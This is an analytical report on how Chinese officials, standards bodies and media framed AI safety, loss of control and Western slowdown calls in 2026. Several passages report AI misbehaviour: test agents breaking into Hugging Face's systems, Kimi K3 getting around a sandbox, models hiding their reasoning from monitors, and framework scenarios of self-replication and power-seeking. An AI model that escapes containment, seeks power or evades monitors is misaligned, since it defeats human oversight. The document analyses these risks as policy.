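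Guangming Daily's *人工智能时代更应绷紧网络安全之弦* (2026) covered the same week for a more educated audience. It lists phishing emails, callers who use deepfakes to pose as relatives, leaked personal data and AI agents with too many permissions, then ends by telling readers to coordinate development and security. It also warns of "extreme loss-of-control risks", but its example is a criminal who hijacks an agent to break into a system. "Loss of control" has a different meaning here, because a person still controls the agent.

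Local sites helped spread these texts. A news site in Yantai reprinted the Guangming Daily comment, and Shaanxi Daily's site carried the China Cyberspace review, which quotes the four questions in full. Another Shaanxi site ran 上观新闻's *人工智能的四个“时代之问”，中国如何作答* (2026), a Shanghai explainer on how China answers the questions. Its summary gives set answers to what Xi had posed as questions for humanity: people-centred AI, equal weight for development and security, opposition to overstretching national security, and multilateralism. Party committees also read Xi's major speeches at regular study sessions, but those sessions usually leave little public record of what members said or understood.

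People's Daily kept using the wording into the winter. It quoted the four questions again on 4 November, in an article about a "people's line of defence" for cybersecurity. On 1 December it returned to Xi's second proposal and called safety and control an increasingly important precondition for high-quality development.

### What Chen Yixin puts under "security"

The slogan does not say what the state wants to secure. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the fullest recent answer in a signed essay in China Cyberspace, which Caixin reported on 13 September. His ministry handles both espionage and political security. According to JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a finance site's reprint of the central passage, he named six risks in this order:

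1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and wage "cognitive warfare" against China.
2. Cyberattacks. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit software flaws.
3. Spying and leaks. Foreign agencies collect data with AI, while Chinese users paste sensitive material into foreign chatbots. Chen also mentions "lobster", an open-source agent tool that was a craze in early 2026 and could let outsiders control a user's device.
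4. Unequal technology. "Relevant countries" use blacklists, export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions amplify bias and blur responsibility, and the law lags behind.
6. War. AI is moving from a supporting part to a key role on the battlefield, for which Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

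Neither loss of control nor job loss has its own heading in this list. Catherine Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the essay does not mention human extinction, and describes Chen's top concern as social stability. That is close, but his first heading is political security, by which he means the security of the political system and its ideology. The broader problems of governing society come fifth.

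Chen's essay, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, opens with eight points of guidance from Xi. The first is that China must treat AI as a strategic industry. Security does not appear until the second, where it is the "baseline requirement" and innovation is the "primary driving force".

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), an American think tank that works on technological competition, lists the remedies that follow from this: stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. They do not include slowing down. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) discusses the essay alongside Beijing's refusal of American proposals for a slowdown, and Chen would probably see no contradiction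 there. If dependence on foreign technology is itself a security risk, then under the fourth heading building Chinese models faster serves both development and security.

### Does the formula give safety real weight?

The best evidence of official concern about losing control of AI comes from Xi, whose words carry more weight than a minister's. Speaking to the Politburo in early 2026, he listed technology getting out of control before ethical lapses and data abuse, and in Shanghai he asked that AI stay under human control. Specialists had also raised the concern earlier. Sheehan finds the first hint of it in policy in September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms for AI, and Sheehan and Singer saw it growing in the 2025 governance framework.

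Others see the same movement outside government. Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that a consensus on AI safety is forming in China, citing Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu, who have both talked publicly about AGI and stressed safety evaluation. *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, a commentary on Chen's essay by the lawyer Hengesbaugh, argues that China has its own reasons to govern AI more strictly. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark even wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project thinks this belief "deserves caution".

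SCSP's Channing Lee offers a different reading. In Lee's account, Americans argue about how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them, while Chinese officials argue about control and speed. The officials' immediate worry is that the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order, and by speed they mainly mean rapid adoption. The State Council's "AI+" programme aims for more than 70 percent adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the planning and industry ministries on the side of speed. China also has scientists who study frontier risks, but they have much less power than either group. Lee admits that this division is imperfect, since the industry ministry helped to issue content-labelling rules and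 the CAC oversees the body behind the safety framework.

Chen's essay, which Lee calls the clearest evidence for this reading, is weaker evidence than Lee suggests. Chen runs the ministry that protects political security, so he would probably list it first whatever the rest of the government thought. If the order of a list proved priority, Xi's remark to the Politburo would mean that loss of control was the leadership's first concern.

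Targets and binding rules are better evidence, and they support Lee. The adoption targets have numbers and dates, while the binding rules deal mostly with political content rather than loss of control. Lee adds that a Chinese developer usually has more to fear today from a content violation than from some future threshold of dangerous capability. So the formula probably leaves room for safety in the engineer's sense, and that room has grown, but stronger institutions back political control and adoption. More speeches about the horse would not change this judgement, but it would change if regulators held back a successful Chinese model because it might escape human control.

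### Who notices the slogan

No public survey appears to have measured how many people recognise the slogan or could explain it, so the number is unknown. Chen puts the users of Chinese AI products at more than 500 million, and People's Daily puts users of generative AI at more than 600 million, but people can use a chatbot without reading a commentary about it. The number of reprints is no better a measure, because editors have to carry Xi's speeches whether or not their readers want them.

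Some people, such as officials, Party members and candidates for civil-service exams, have good reason to learn the slogan's wording. The evidence on whether anyone else notices it is anecdotal. A contributor to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, an expert forum from Stanford's DigiChina, visited the exhibition at the conference, which Xi had opened, and found many visitors gathered around the humanoid robots. At another stand, the Chinese AI company Moonshot offered people who followed it on the social media app RedNote a chance to win free tokens, which pay for use of its models. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times, found that AI doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many in China. That finding is consistent with the public having heard that the state has AI under control, but it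 is equally consistent with most people never having noticed the slogan.

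## Official warnings that AI could escape human control

In September 2024, Chinese specialists wrote into official guidance that AI might one day compete with people for control. This was nearly two years before Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must stay under human control. Later texts have described the danger in stronger terms and appeared in higher-ranking publications. The strongest warning so far came in November 2026, when an author in Qiushi wrote that AI could threaten human survival.

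### One risk in three frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures that specialists prepare under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). China has released a new version every September since 2024. According to Sheehan and Singer, the contributors to version 2.0 include the main government-linked technical organisations, research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. No senior leader has signed the text.

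*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the passage on loss of control in the first two versions of the framework. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes a new phrase in version 3.0, "self-accelerating trend". The table combines the two accounts. A dash means the account does not mention the point, though the framework may still contain it.

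| Point | September 2024 | September 2025 (2.0) | September 2026 (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obtains outside resources | Yes | Yes | – |
| AI replicates itself | Yes | Yes | – |
| AI becomes self-aware | Yes | – | – |
| AI seeks power | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sudden leap in intelligence | No | Yes, before the other steps | – |
| Self-accelerating trend | – | – | Yes, as something AI already shows |
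| How likely | "Could not be ruled out" | Could happen | Open question that needs "attention and vigilance" |

The risks on the 2024 list make most sense as steps that build on one another. A system that can get its own money or computing power no longer depends on its operators. If it can also copy itself, switching off one copy does not stop it, and if it gains power over other systems or people, it can keep them from interfering. None of these steps requires self-awareness, so Yang's point that AI has no consciousness applies only to the list's self-awareness item.

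In 2025 the drafters added a sudden leap in AI's abilities to the scenario, which makes it harder to guard against. If AI improves gradually, testers can expect to see and correct small failures before large ones occur. After a sudden leap, an earlier model's test results are weak evidence of how the new one will behave. Acceleration is a different problem. As improvements arrive faster, regulators have less time after each one.

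The first two versions described something that might happen. Version 3.0, according to Thorbecke, describes the trend as one AI has already shown, but leaves open whether it could exceed human control. The Korea Times, which carried Thorbecke's column, dropped this caution in its summary box, which describes a trend "that could exceed human control". Thorbecke also quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American developers discuss. Xu said Chinese companies might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks".

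The proposed countermeasures only partly address this scenario. Version 2.0 lists human control first in its appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, but the circuit breakers and "one-click control" would help mainly if a system runs in one place and its operators notice the trouble in time. They would help much less if the system had already copied itself elsewhere, as in this scenario.

Experts who explained version 2.0 to Chinese readers were blunter than the drafters. The Straits Times reports that one interpretation on the CAC's website referred to the possibility of AI "breaking loose" and said the new principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Hong's two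 examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour. Talk of human survival had therefore appeared about a year before Qiushi printed it, but on a regulator's website and under experts' names.

### From frameworks to standards

Standards bodies can turn a voluntary framework into requirements. TC260 is the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. In January 2025, four months after the first framework was published, the committee released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these standards were in force by that October, and Sheehan and Singer report that they covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Labelling helps people recognise fake videos, but it does not stop an AI system from resisting correction.

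Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework's grading scheme considers how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The first criterion bears on loss of control because it would let regulators treat a very capable system strictly even when its current use is harmless. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic. It is meant for each sector's regulators to adopt and adapt to their own rules.

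Thorbecke takes the English release of version 3.0 as a sign that it was aimed at Western readers. The two earlier versions also had official English translations, yet Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The CAC launched that version during the domestic Cybersecurity Publicity Week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. The general public was not the main audience in either account, and the annual Publicity Week mostly gave people advice about how to behave online.

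### The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using other software, with less supervision than a chatbot. In May 2026 the CAC issued joint guidelines on them. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines list four security risks: data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control". Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

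"Operational" makes the term much narrower than in the frameworks. An agent that keeps deleting emails after its owner has told it to stop is out of control in this sense, even if it is not seeking power and has not copied itself. The narrower meaning is useful because engineers can test whether an agent stops when told to, while nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether an agent will later try to gain power. Some of the skills also carry over, since a company that cannot interrupt an ordinary agent is unlikely to be able to interrupt a much more capable one.

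The rule that users have the final say is harder to apply. An agent is useful because it takes hundreds of small steps without asking. Requiring approval for every step would remove most of that benefit, but users who only approve the task at the start may not notice when a step goes wrong. The Straits Times does not report how the guidelines resolve this or mention any penalty for developers who don't comply.

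Chinese AI agents have already given regulators reason to care. In August, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model during testing. The Straits Times says the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke attributes the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. Chinese standards allow for outside safety assessments commissioned by developers and for audits of open models by outside bodies and researchers. But China has made no proposal like Anthropic's for independent monitors inside AI companies. At a United Nations meeting in August, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, Sun Xiaobo, said China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. A law would be better evidence than any of these texts that China treats the risk as a priority, depending on what it required.

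### The Qiushi article of November 2026

Until November, Qiushi had treated control mainly as a question about people. "Let technology forever remain a human tool", an essay signed Wen Ping in the issue of 16 July, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, asked whether people would give up their judgement to algorithms. Wen's deeper fear was that AI would come to decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public could neither understand nor question it, turning society into a giant testing ground for algorithms. In this account, people lose control by handing it over, which can happen even if AI has no goals of its own.

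Wen's description of AI as an extension of "materialised labour and human intellect" repeats a sentence from Yang's June essay in Qiushi's sister magazine almost word for word. The view of AI as a tool appeared in Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, five weeks after it appeared in that invited expert's essay.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Qiushi gave a different kind of warning on 16 November, about an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is hard to reconcile with what the same journal had printed four months earlier, since a hammer doesn't develop goals.

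The article was probably "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance" (《如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战》), signed Qing Yuan (青原). A later digest on Qiushi's website directs readers to it, and the site's file date of 14 November fits an article prepared for the 16 November issue, the year's twenty-second. Qing Yuan seems to be a pen name for the journal's own writers. If so, the article carries more weight than an invited expert's essay but much less than a speech by Xi. It would also carry more weight if it appeared near Xi's opening speech than near the back of the issue, but its position is unclear.

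If the two texts do belong together, the digest, published on 27 November, gives a good idea of the proposed remedies. It calls on countries to develop and share tools for finding risks, so that governance keeps up with technology. It recommends that each country choose rules that suit it, leave industry room to experiment and set red lines. It says rival blocs will not agree on everything soon, so governments should begin with less sensitive areas such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It also calls for long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons.

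Building trust through years of joint weather forecasting is sensible diplomacy, but it may be too slow to address a threat to human survival, particularly if AI's abilities suddenly surge. jacquesthibs confirms that the November article does not call for slowing AI development.

### Explosion or burst

The key term can be translated in two ways. The English phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off a runaway series of improvements. Chinese authors usually translate Good's idea as 智能爆炸, using the word for a bomb exploding. Qiushi used 爆发, which can describe a volcano erupting, an epidemic breaking out, or an industry suddenly taking off. Yang used it in the last sense in June when he wrote of the 爆发 of deep learning. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers therefore understand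 the November phrase as a looser "intelligence burst".

The choice between "explosion" and "burst" affects the cause of the danger more than the danger itself. "Explosion" describes a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, while "burst" may mean only that AI is getting better very fast. In either translation, the next step is AI with its own goals and a threat to human survival, which is a far stronger warning than any in the three frameworks as press accounts describe them.

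Two of China's best-known AI companies are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves or their successors more capable. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If "explosion" is the right translation, the Party's theory journal was warning about a possible result of this work.

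### A stronger warning or a new policy?

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the article contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy. These readings are compatible because Sheehan's claim is about the wording and the journal's rank, not about what the government will do.

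Sheehan's description fits the earlier texts well. The 2025 commentary on the CAC website mentioned human survival, but it had only the authority of an expert's opinion. In July, a columnist on Qiushi's website called loss of control a real risk, though a web column commits the Party to very little. Xi, who has more authority than any journal, has spoken of loss of control, but in the Shanghai speech he did not speak of AI threatening human survival.

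The article came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Because it discussed global governance, the article could also have prepared Party officials for such an agreement. This is a guess based on the dates, however, and China's own record of the meeting is short.

The sceptics have the better case on policy for now. The article contains no call to slow down, and neither of the Party newspaper pieces discussed below, which appeared in the following weeks, takes up its claim about survival. But the article's publication probably matters to people inside the system even if no rule changes. A scientist who wants to write about extinction, or an editor deciding whether to print such a piece, can now cite a precedent in the Party's main theory journal.

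### What other outlets and readers did with it

Three days after the warning, Guangming Daily carried an article by two academics on the gap between countries with and without AI. They devote a single phrase to preventing AI from getting out of control. They propose spreading knowledge, building capacity and negotiating rules together, through measures such as training courses and telecom base stations. These would do little against a machine with its own goals, so "loss of control" here seems to mean little more than AI developing badly.

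On 1 December People's Daily published an article by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, and Qiushi's website reposted it the same morning. Zhang names systems getting out of control and malicious abuse as causes of harm to public safety and ethics. Zhang proposes that developers apply safety requirements from research through to a model's retirement, and that high-risk systems have close monitoring, audit trails and a human backstop. The article does not mention human survival. Neither does Qiushi's digest of 27 November, although it repeats Xi's demand for human control and, like Xi, compares AI to a fine horse.

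These three texts show that the warning had not become a set phrase that every author on AI had to repeat, as "coordinate development and security" is. They are too few to show that Xinhua, People's Daily and CCTV all ignored it. The wider press could already discuss superintelligence before November. In January, People's Daily had published a conversation with the scientist Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to the subject.

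There is little evidence about Chinese readers. Some read the article closely, as the disagreement over "burst" shows, but they probably already followed AI policy. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Readers who share that outlook have a reason to prefer "burst", because they expect AI to catch up with people and have thought less about what might happen after it passes them. It is unknown how many people outside these circles saw the warning.

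## How state media report Western extinction warnings and trouble at AI labs

Until Qiushi printed its own warning in November 2026, Chinese readers had encountered talk of human extinction mostly as foreign news. Three such stories broke in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days.

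Xinhua and other state outlets reported the letter, the extinction statement and the fight over Altman mainly as news from the foreign technology industry. None of these stories required editors to defend China. The letter addressed every laboratory but would mostly have delayed American ones, since Chinese models were still behind GPT-4. The extinction statement proposed no measures, and the fight over Altman took place inside one American company. It is unclear how much coverage the three stories got. Chen and colleagues' count of ChatGPT news covers the same months, but its topics are too broad to isolate these stories.

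Two episodes from 2026 tell us more, because in the second the warning came with demands about China.

### The Hugging Face incident on Qiushi's website

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 24 July, Qiushi's website carried Zhong Yan's column about the incident, titled roughly "Who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"

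Zhong begins by saying that what people had long feared had finally happened, and mentions Americans who saw a rehearsal for *The Terminator*. Zhong then explains more calmly that the agents bore nobody any malice, and compares them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI, which uses up the whole planet because its only goal is to make paper clips. Zhong adds that even if everything people say to an agent is safe, the finished job may not be, because hundreds or thousands of small steps can add up to a route that the agent's designers never imagined.

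Zhong's argument is close to that of Western safety researchers. Yang Jianlei offers the reassurance that AI has no consciousness, but in Zhong's account AI does not need consciousness to be dangerous.

Zhong then asks how likely loss of control is. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, put the chance at 10 to 20 percent when he spoke in Shanghai in 2025. Elon Musk expects AI to overtake human intelligence by 2030 and thinks it could threaten human survival. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees and thinks people who fear an AI takeover are largely projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong presents LeCun's view fairly but concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real. The column mentions no Chinese scientists. It relies on Western experts to describe the danger and presents Xi's four questions and four proposals, from the Shanghai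 conference the week before, as the response.

Zhong's answer to the title's question is American policy. Zhong writes that the European Union regulates AI so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong treats the incident as proof of this criticism of the United States. One incident is weak evidence for that, and it looked weaker a few weeks later, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also got around its sandbox.

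Most of Zhong's remedies repeat Xi's. The more specific ones call on developers to define what an AI agent may decide, keep records that let people trace its actions, and warn users about risks. Zhong also says leading companies should develop AI prudently and fit guardrails to their models. The column urges countries to encourage open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with the other proposals because a developer cannot recall a published model that proves dangerous. Zhong does not discuss slowing AI development, but insists that refusing to develop or use AI is not the answer.

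### Two alarming stories on 10 September

The September debate began on 8 September when, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

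Two days later Guangming Online, the website of the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, carried a report from Global Times, a strongly nationalist newspaper. The report was based on a story in the American outlet Axios. In Cowhig's translation, it opens with three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. It then says they were not warning of an imminent threat, though the technology was advancing far faster than expected. The headline also mentions extinction, but places it "in the future" rather than within the decade. The opening reports the warning without mentioning the researchers' motives, American hegemony or competition with China.

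That afternoon Guancha (观察者网), a privately owned, nationalist news site in Shanghai, published *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a much longer article about an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Its headline says that an "alien mind" is being born and may slip out of human control. Guancha is not state media, but the article shows how seriously a Chinese site could take a foreign warning that week.

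In the writer's account of Pachocki's argument, engineers work like gardeners. They set up a network, feed it data and wait to see what grows, instead of writing the rules by which a modern model thinks. Getting a model to carry out a task honestly is hard, and getting it to act well in situations that nobody foresaw is much harder. An apprentice told to clean a corridor should stop if the building catches fire, but no laboratory test can prove that a model would do the same.

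The article explains why one of the main safeguards is weakening. Developers have had models write out their reasoning before they answer so that people can check it. But that reasoning is now mixed with outside tool use and messages to other agents. Models are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning shows, and they can make difficult decisions without writing out their reasoning. Meanwhile, AI is doing more of the work of building AI. At OpenAI, coding agents already work 3.1 times as many hours as the human researchers.

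The writer's one criticism of Pachocki is that he asked laboratories to slow down until the world had agreed on a minimum safety standard, yet said OpenAI must keep developing stronger models, partly to defend against attacks by other people's AI. The article calls this a bitter irony and compares it to the nuclear arms race, in which no leader could safely stop alone. It doesn't call the warning a marketing trick or an American plot, and it ends by telling readers that there is not much time left.

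### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow down. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had considered a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as that one, could take over the entire internet. He warns against blaming OpenAI alone, since milder incidents have happened across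 the industry, including at Anthropic.

He also explains why he would slow down now, even though he saw little sense in the 2023 pause letter. The models of that time could not act as agents or deceive anyone very well, so studying their safety was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if they used the time well.

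His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, provided each side can verify what the other is doing.

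The problem for Chinese readers was how Amodei wanted to achieve the slowdown. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, and against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

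These demands are part of his argument for slowing down. If American laboratories are nine months ahead, they can give up at most nine months before a Chinese laboratory passes them. If chip limits widen that lead, they also allow more time for safety work. A Chinese official could understand this reasoning and still refuse, because it requires China to fall further behind first and then trust the United States to negotiate fairly. Chip limits also don't by themselves make a Chinese laboratory more careful.

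### The "Cold War playbook" commentary

Global Times replied within a day in a commentary. Beijing Daily reposted the Chinese text at 17:36 on 13 September, and English-language reports followed on the 14th. In the headline, Global Times accuses America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script aimed at China's AI.

The Global Times commentator says that Amodei's essay looks like a call for "anti-involution" (反内卷), a popular Chinese term for ending competition that exhausts everyone and benefits nobody. The commentator then lists the essay's measures against China and says the real purpose is to protect American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. The commentator does mention that Amodei wanted a joint slowdown with China after the restrictions, but says almost nothing about why he wanted a slowdown at all. The risk of losing control is mentioned, but not recursive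 self-improvement, the Hugging Face incident or the plan for outside evaluators.

Halfway through, though, the commentator concedes that AI's rapid development has brought security risks, ethical problems and a danger of technology running out of control, and calls these a problem facing all humanity. The commentator accuses Amodei of politicizing that problem, and argues that shutting China out would increase the danger and make a slowdown pointless. The commentator does not explain how exclusion would increase the danger. One plausible way is that labs in each country would stop learning from the other's accidents.

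Foreign readers mostly missed the commentator's concession that the risk of losing control exists. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the attack on American hegemony and the claim that excluding China would raise that risk, but it leaves out the concession. Reuters also calls the piece an editorial, which suggests more authority than the Chinese reposts do. The reposts credit only Global Times' account, and Stan describes the piece as a commentary that circulated on WeChat.

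On the same evening Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, made a stronger claim than Amodei's, writing that AI was becoming more self-aware and showing signs of betraying humanity. But Hu treated this as an American problem. He described American AI as an enormous brain on a feeble body, short of electricity, factories and useful work, so that it gets bored and makes trouble. In his view, China's AI is healthy because it has all of these. Nothing in the Hugging Face incident supports the idea that AI agents behave better when they have factory work to do.

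Hu also told readers that "pacing" does not mean slowing, and that the Americans want to set the pace and have everyone else follow. The English word can have that sense, but Amodei explicitly writes that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Hu's reading fits the essay's demand for a lasting American lead much better than it fits the rest of the essay.

### "Fear-mongering" or "threat narratives"

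The official reply came at the foreign ministry's regular briefing on 14 September. A Reuters reporter asked about the call to slow down and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said all parties should promote AI that is open, inclusive and good for everyone. He then raised an objection that differs slightly between English and Chinese.

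| Version | What the reporter asked about | What Guo objected to first |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry, English | The call to slow down; a Chinese advantage as a risk to the United States | "Fear-mongering" |
| Xinhua, Chinese | The call to slow down; China "keeping its lead" as a risk to the United States | "Spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事) |
| CCTV4, Chinese | American AI companies calling China's AI a threat | "Spreading all kinds of threat narratives" |

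In English, "fear-mongering" sounds like a dismissal of anyone who says AI might kill people. The Chinese phrase is closer to the ministry's old complaint about foreigners who talk up a "China threat", and that is its only natural meaning in CCTV4's version. Xinhua's headline refers to "AI threat narratives", which could mean either, and Guo may have intended both. The English word has spread more widely. In October, Thorbecke wrote that Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings about AI as "fearmongering", a claim the Chinese versions support less strongly than the English does.

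The two Chinese reports also changed the question. CCTV4 dropped the call to slow down, so its viewers saw China answering an insult. The text accompanies a short video, and the editor may simply have wanted a shorter caption. Xinhua kept the call but presented a hypothetical Chinese lead as a real one, so someone who read only its report would think an American executive had admitted that China was winning. Amodei actually believes that the United States is ahead and should stay ahead.

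### The case that Anthropic acted out of self-interest

For foreign readers, Global Times focused less on the Cold War and more on Anthropic's commercial motives. It published *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) in English on 14 September, and People's Daily Online reran it the same day. The reporters counted twelve mentions of China in Amodei's essay and interviewed three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who sees a consensus on AI safety forming in China, said Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain status and higher valuations when people think their technology is dangerous, but he also said long-term risks deserve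 to be taken seriously.

On 16 September China Daily, the English-language newspaper that the Party publishes mainly for foreigners, joined the criticism of Amodei. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Morales, 2026) reports the newspaper's view that he wanted "to blunt China's AI advance".

Global Times made the fullest version of the case two days later in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). The reporters acknowledge "legitimate safety concerns" but say their investigation found an "ulterior motive", the wish to keep control of the market. They cite Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market, which had become public the day before Amodei's essay, and its commitments to buy huge amounts of computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. They also note that large firms can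 afford outside audits and safety tests, while newcomers often cannot.

The third part is the strongest. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules to protect itself, and it can happen even if everyone involved sincerely wants safety. The argument from timing is weaker. The essay came a day after the news of the share sale, but it also came four days after Coxon's resignation and six days after Pachocki's essay. According to Jinduan (锦缎), a Chinese business commentary account, Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year, so a coming share sale doesn't explain why he agreed with Amodei.

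The charge that Anthropic kept accelerating is also weaker evidence than the reporters think. A fishing company can honestly want a quota for the whole fleet and keep fishing until there is one, because if it stopped alone, the others would take its catch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. A company that wanted rules for everyone would do this, but so would one that hoped to shape the rules in its own favour.

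Americans had made similar accusations. David Sacks, a former White House AI official whom the reporters quote, called the proposal regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. Other Western critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, feared that the plan would help China, the opposite of what Global Times feared.

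Some Chinese readers could read a more balanced account. On the morning of the 14th, Jinduan's commentator accurately set out both of Amodei's reasons and called them sound, then turned to the share sale and Anthropic's slowing revenue growth. The commentator wrote that when the leaders of a race all ask for a speed limit, either there is a cliff ahead or they want to make their lead permanent, and that the cruellest possibility is that both are true. Global Times argued only that they want to make their lead permanent.

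### Do they reject the slowdown or only the limits on China?

One explanation of this coverage is that Chinese outlets accept the danger and reject only remedies that restrict China. Another is that they oppose any slowdown and cite the chip limits as a convenient reason.

| Text | The danger | Slowing down | Limits on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiushi website, 24 July | Real | Not discussed | Opposes stretching "national security" |
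| Guancha on Pachocki, 10 September | Real and urgent | Sympathetic | Not raised |
| Global Times commentary, 13 September | Real | Pointless if it excludes China | Hostile |
| Guancha on Amodei, 14 September | Real | Reported, with doubts about motives | Hostile |
| Foreign ministry, 14 September | Not mentioned | Not addressed | Opposes "confrontation" |
| Global Times investigation, 18 September | "Legitimate" concerns | Hostile | Hostile |

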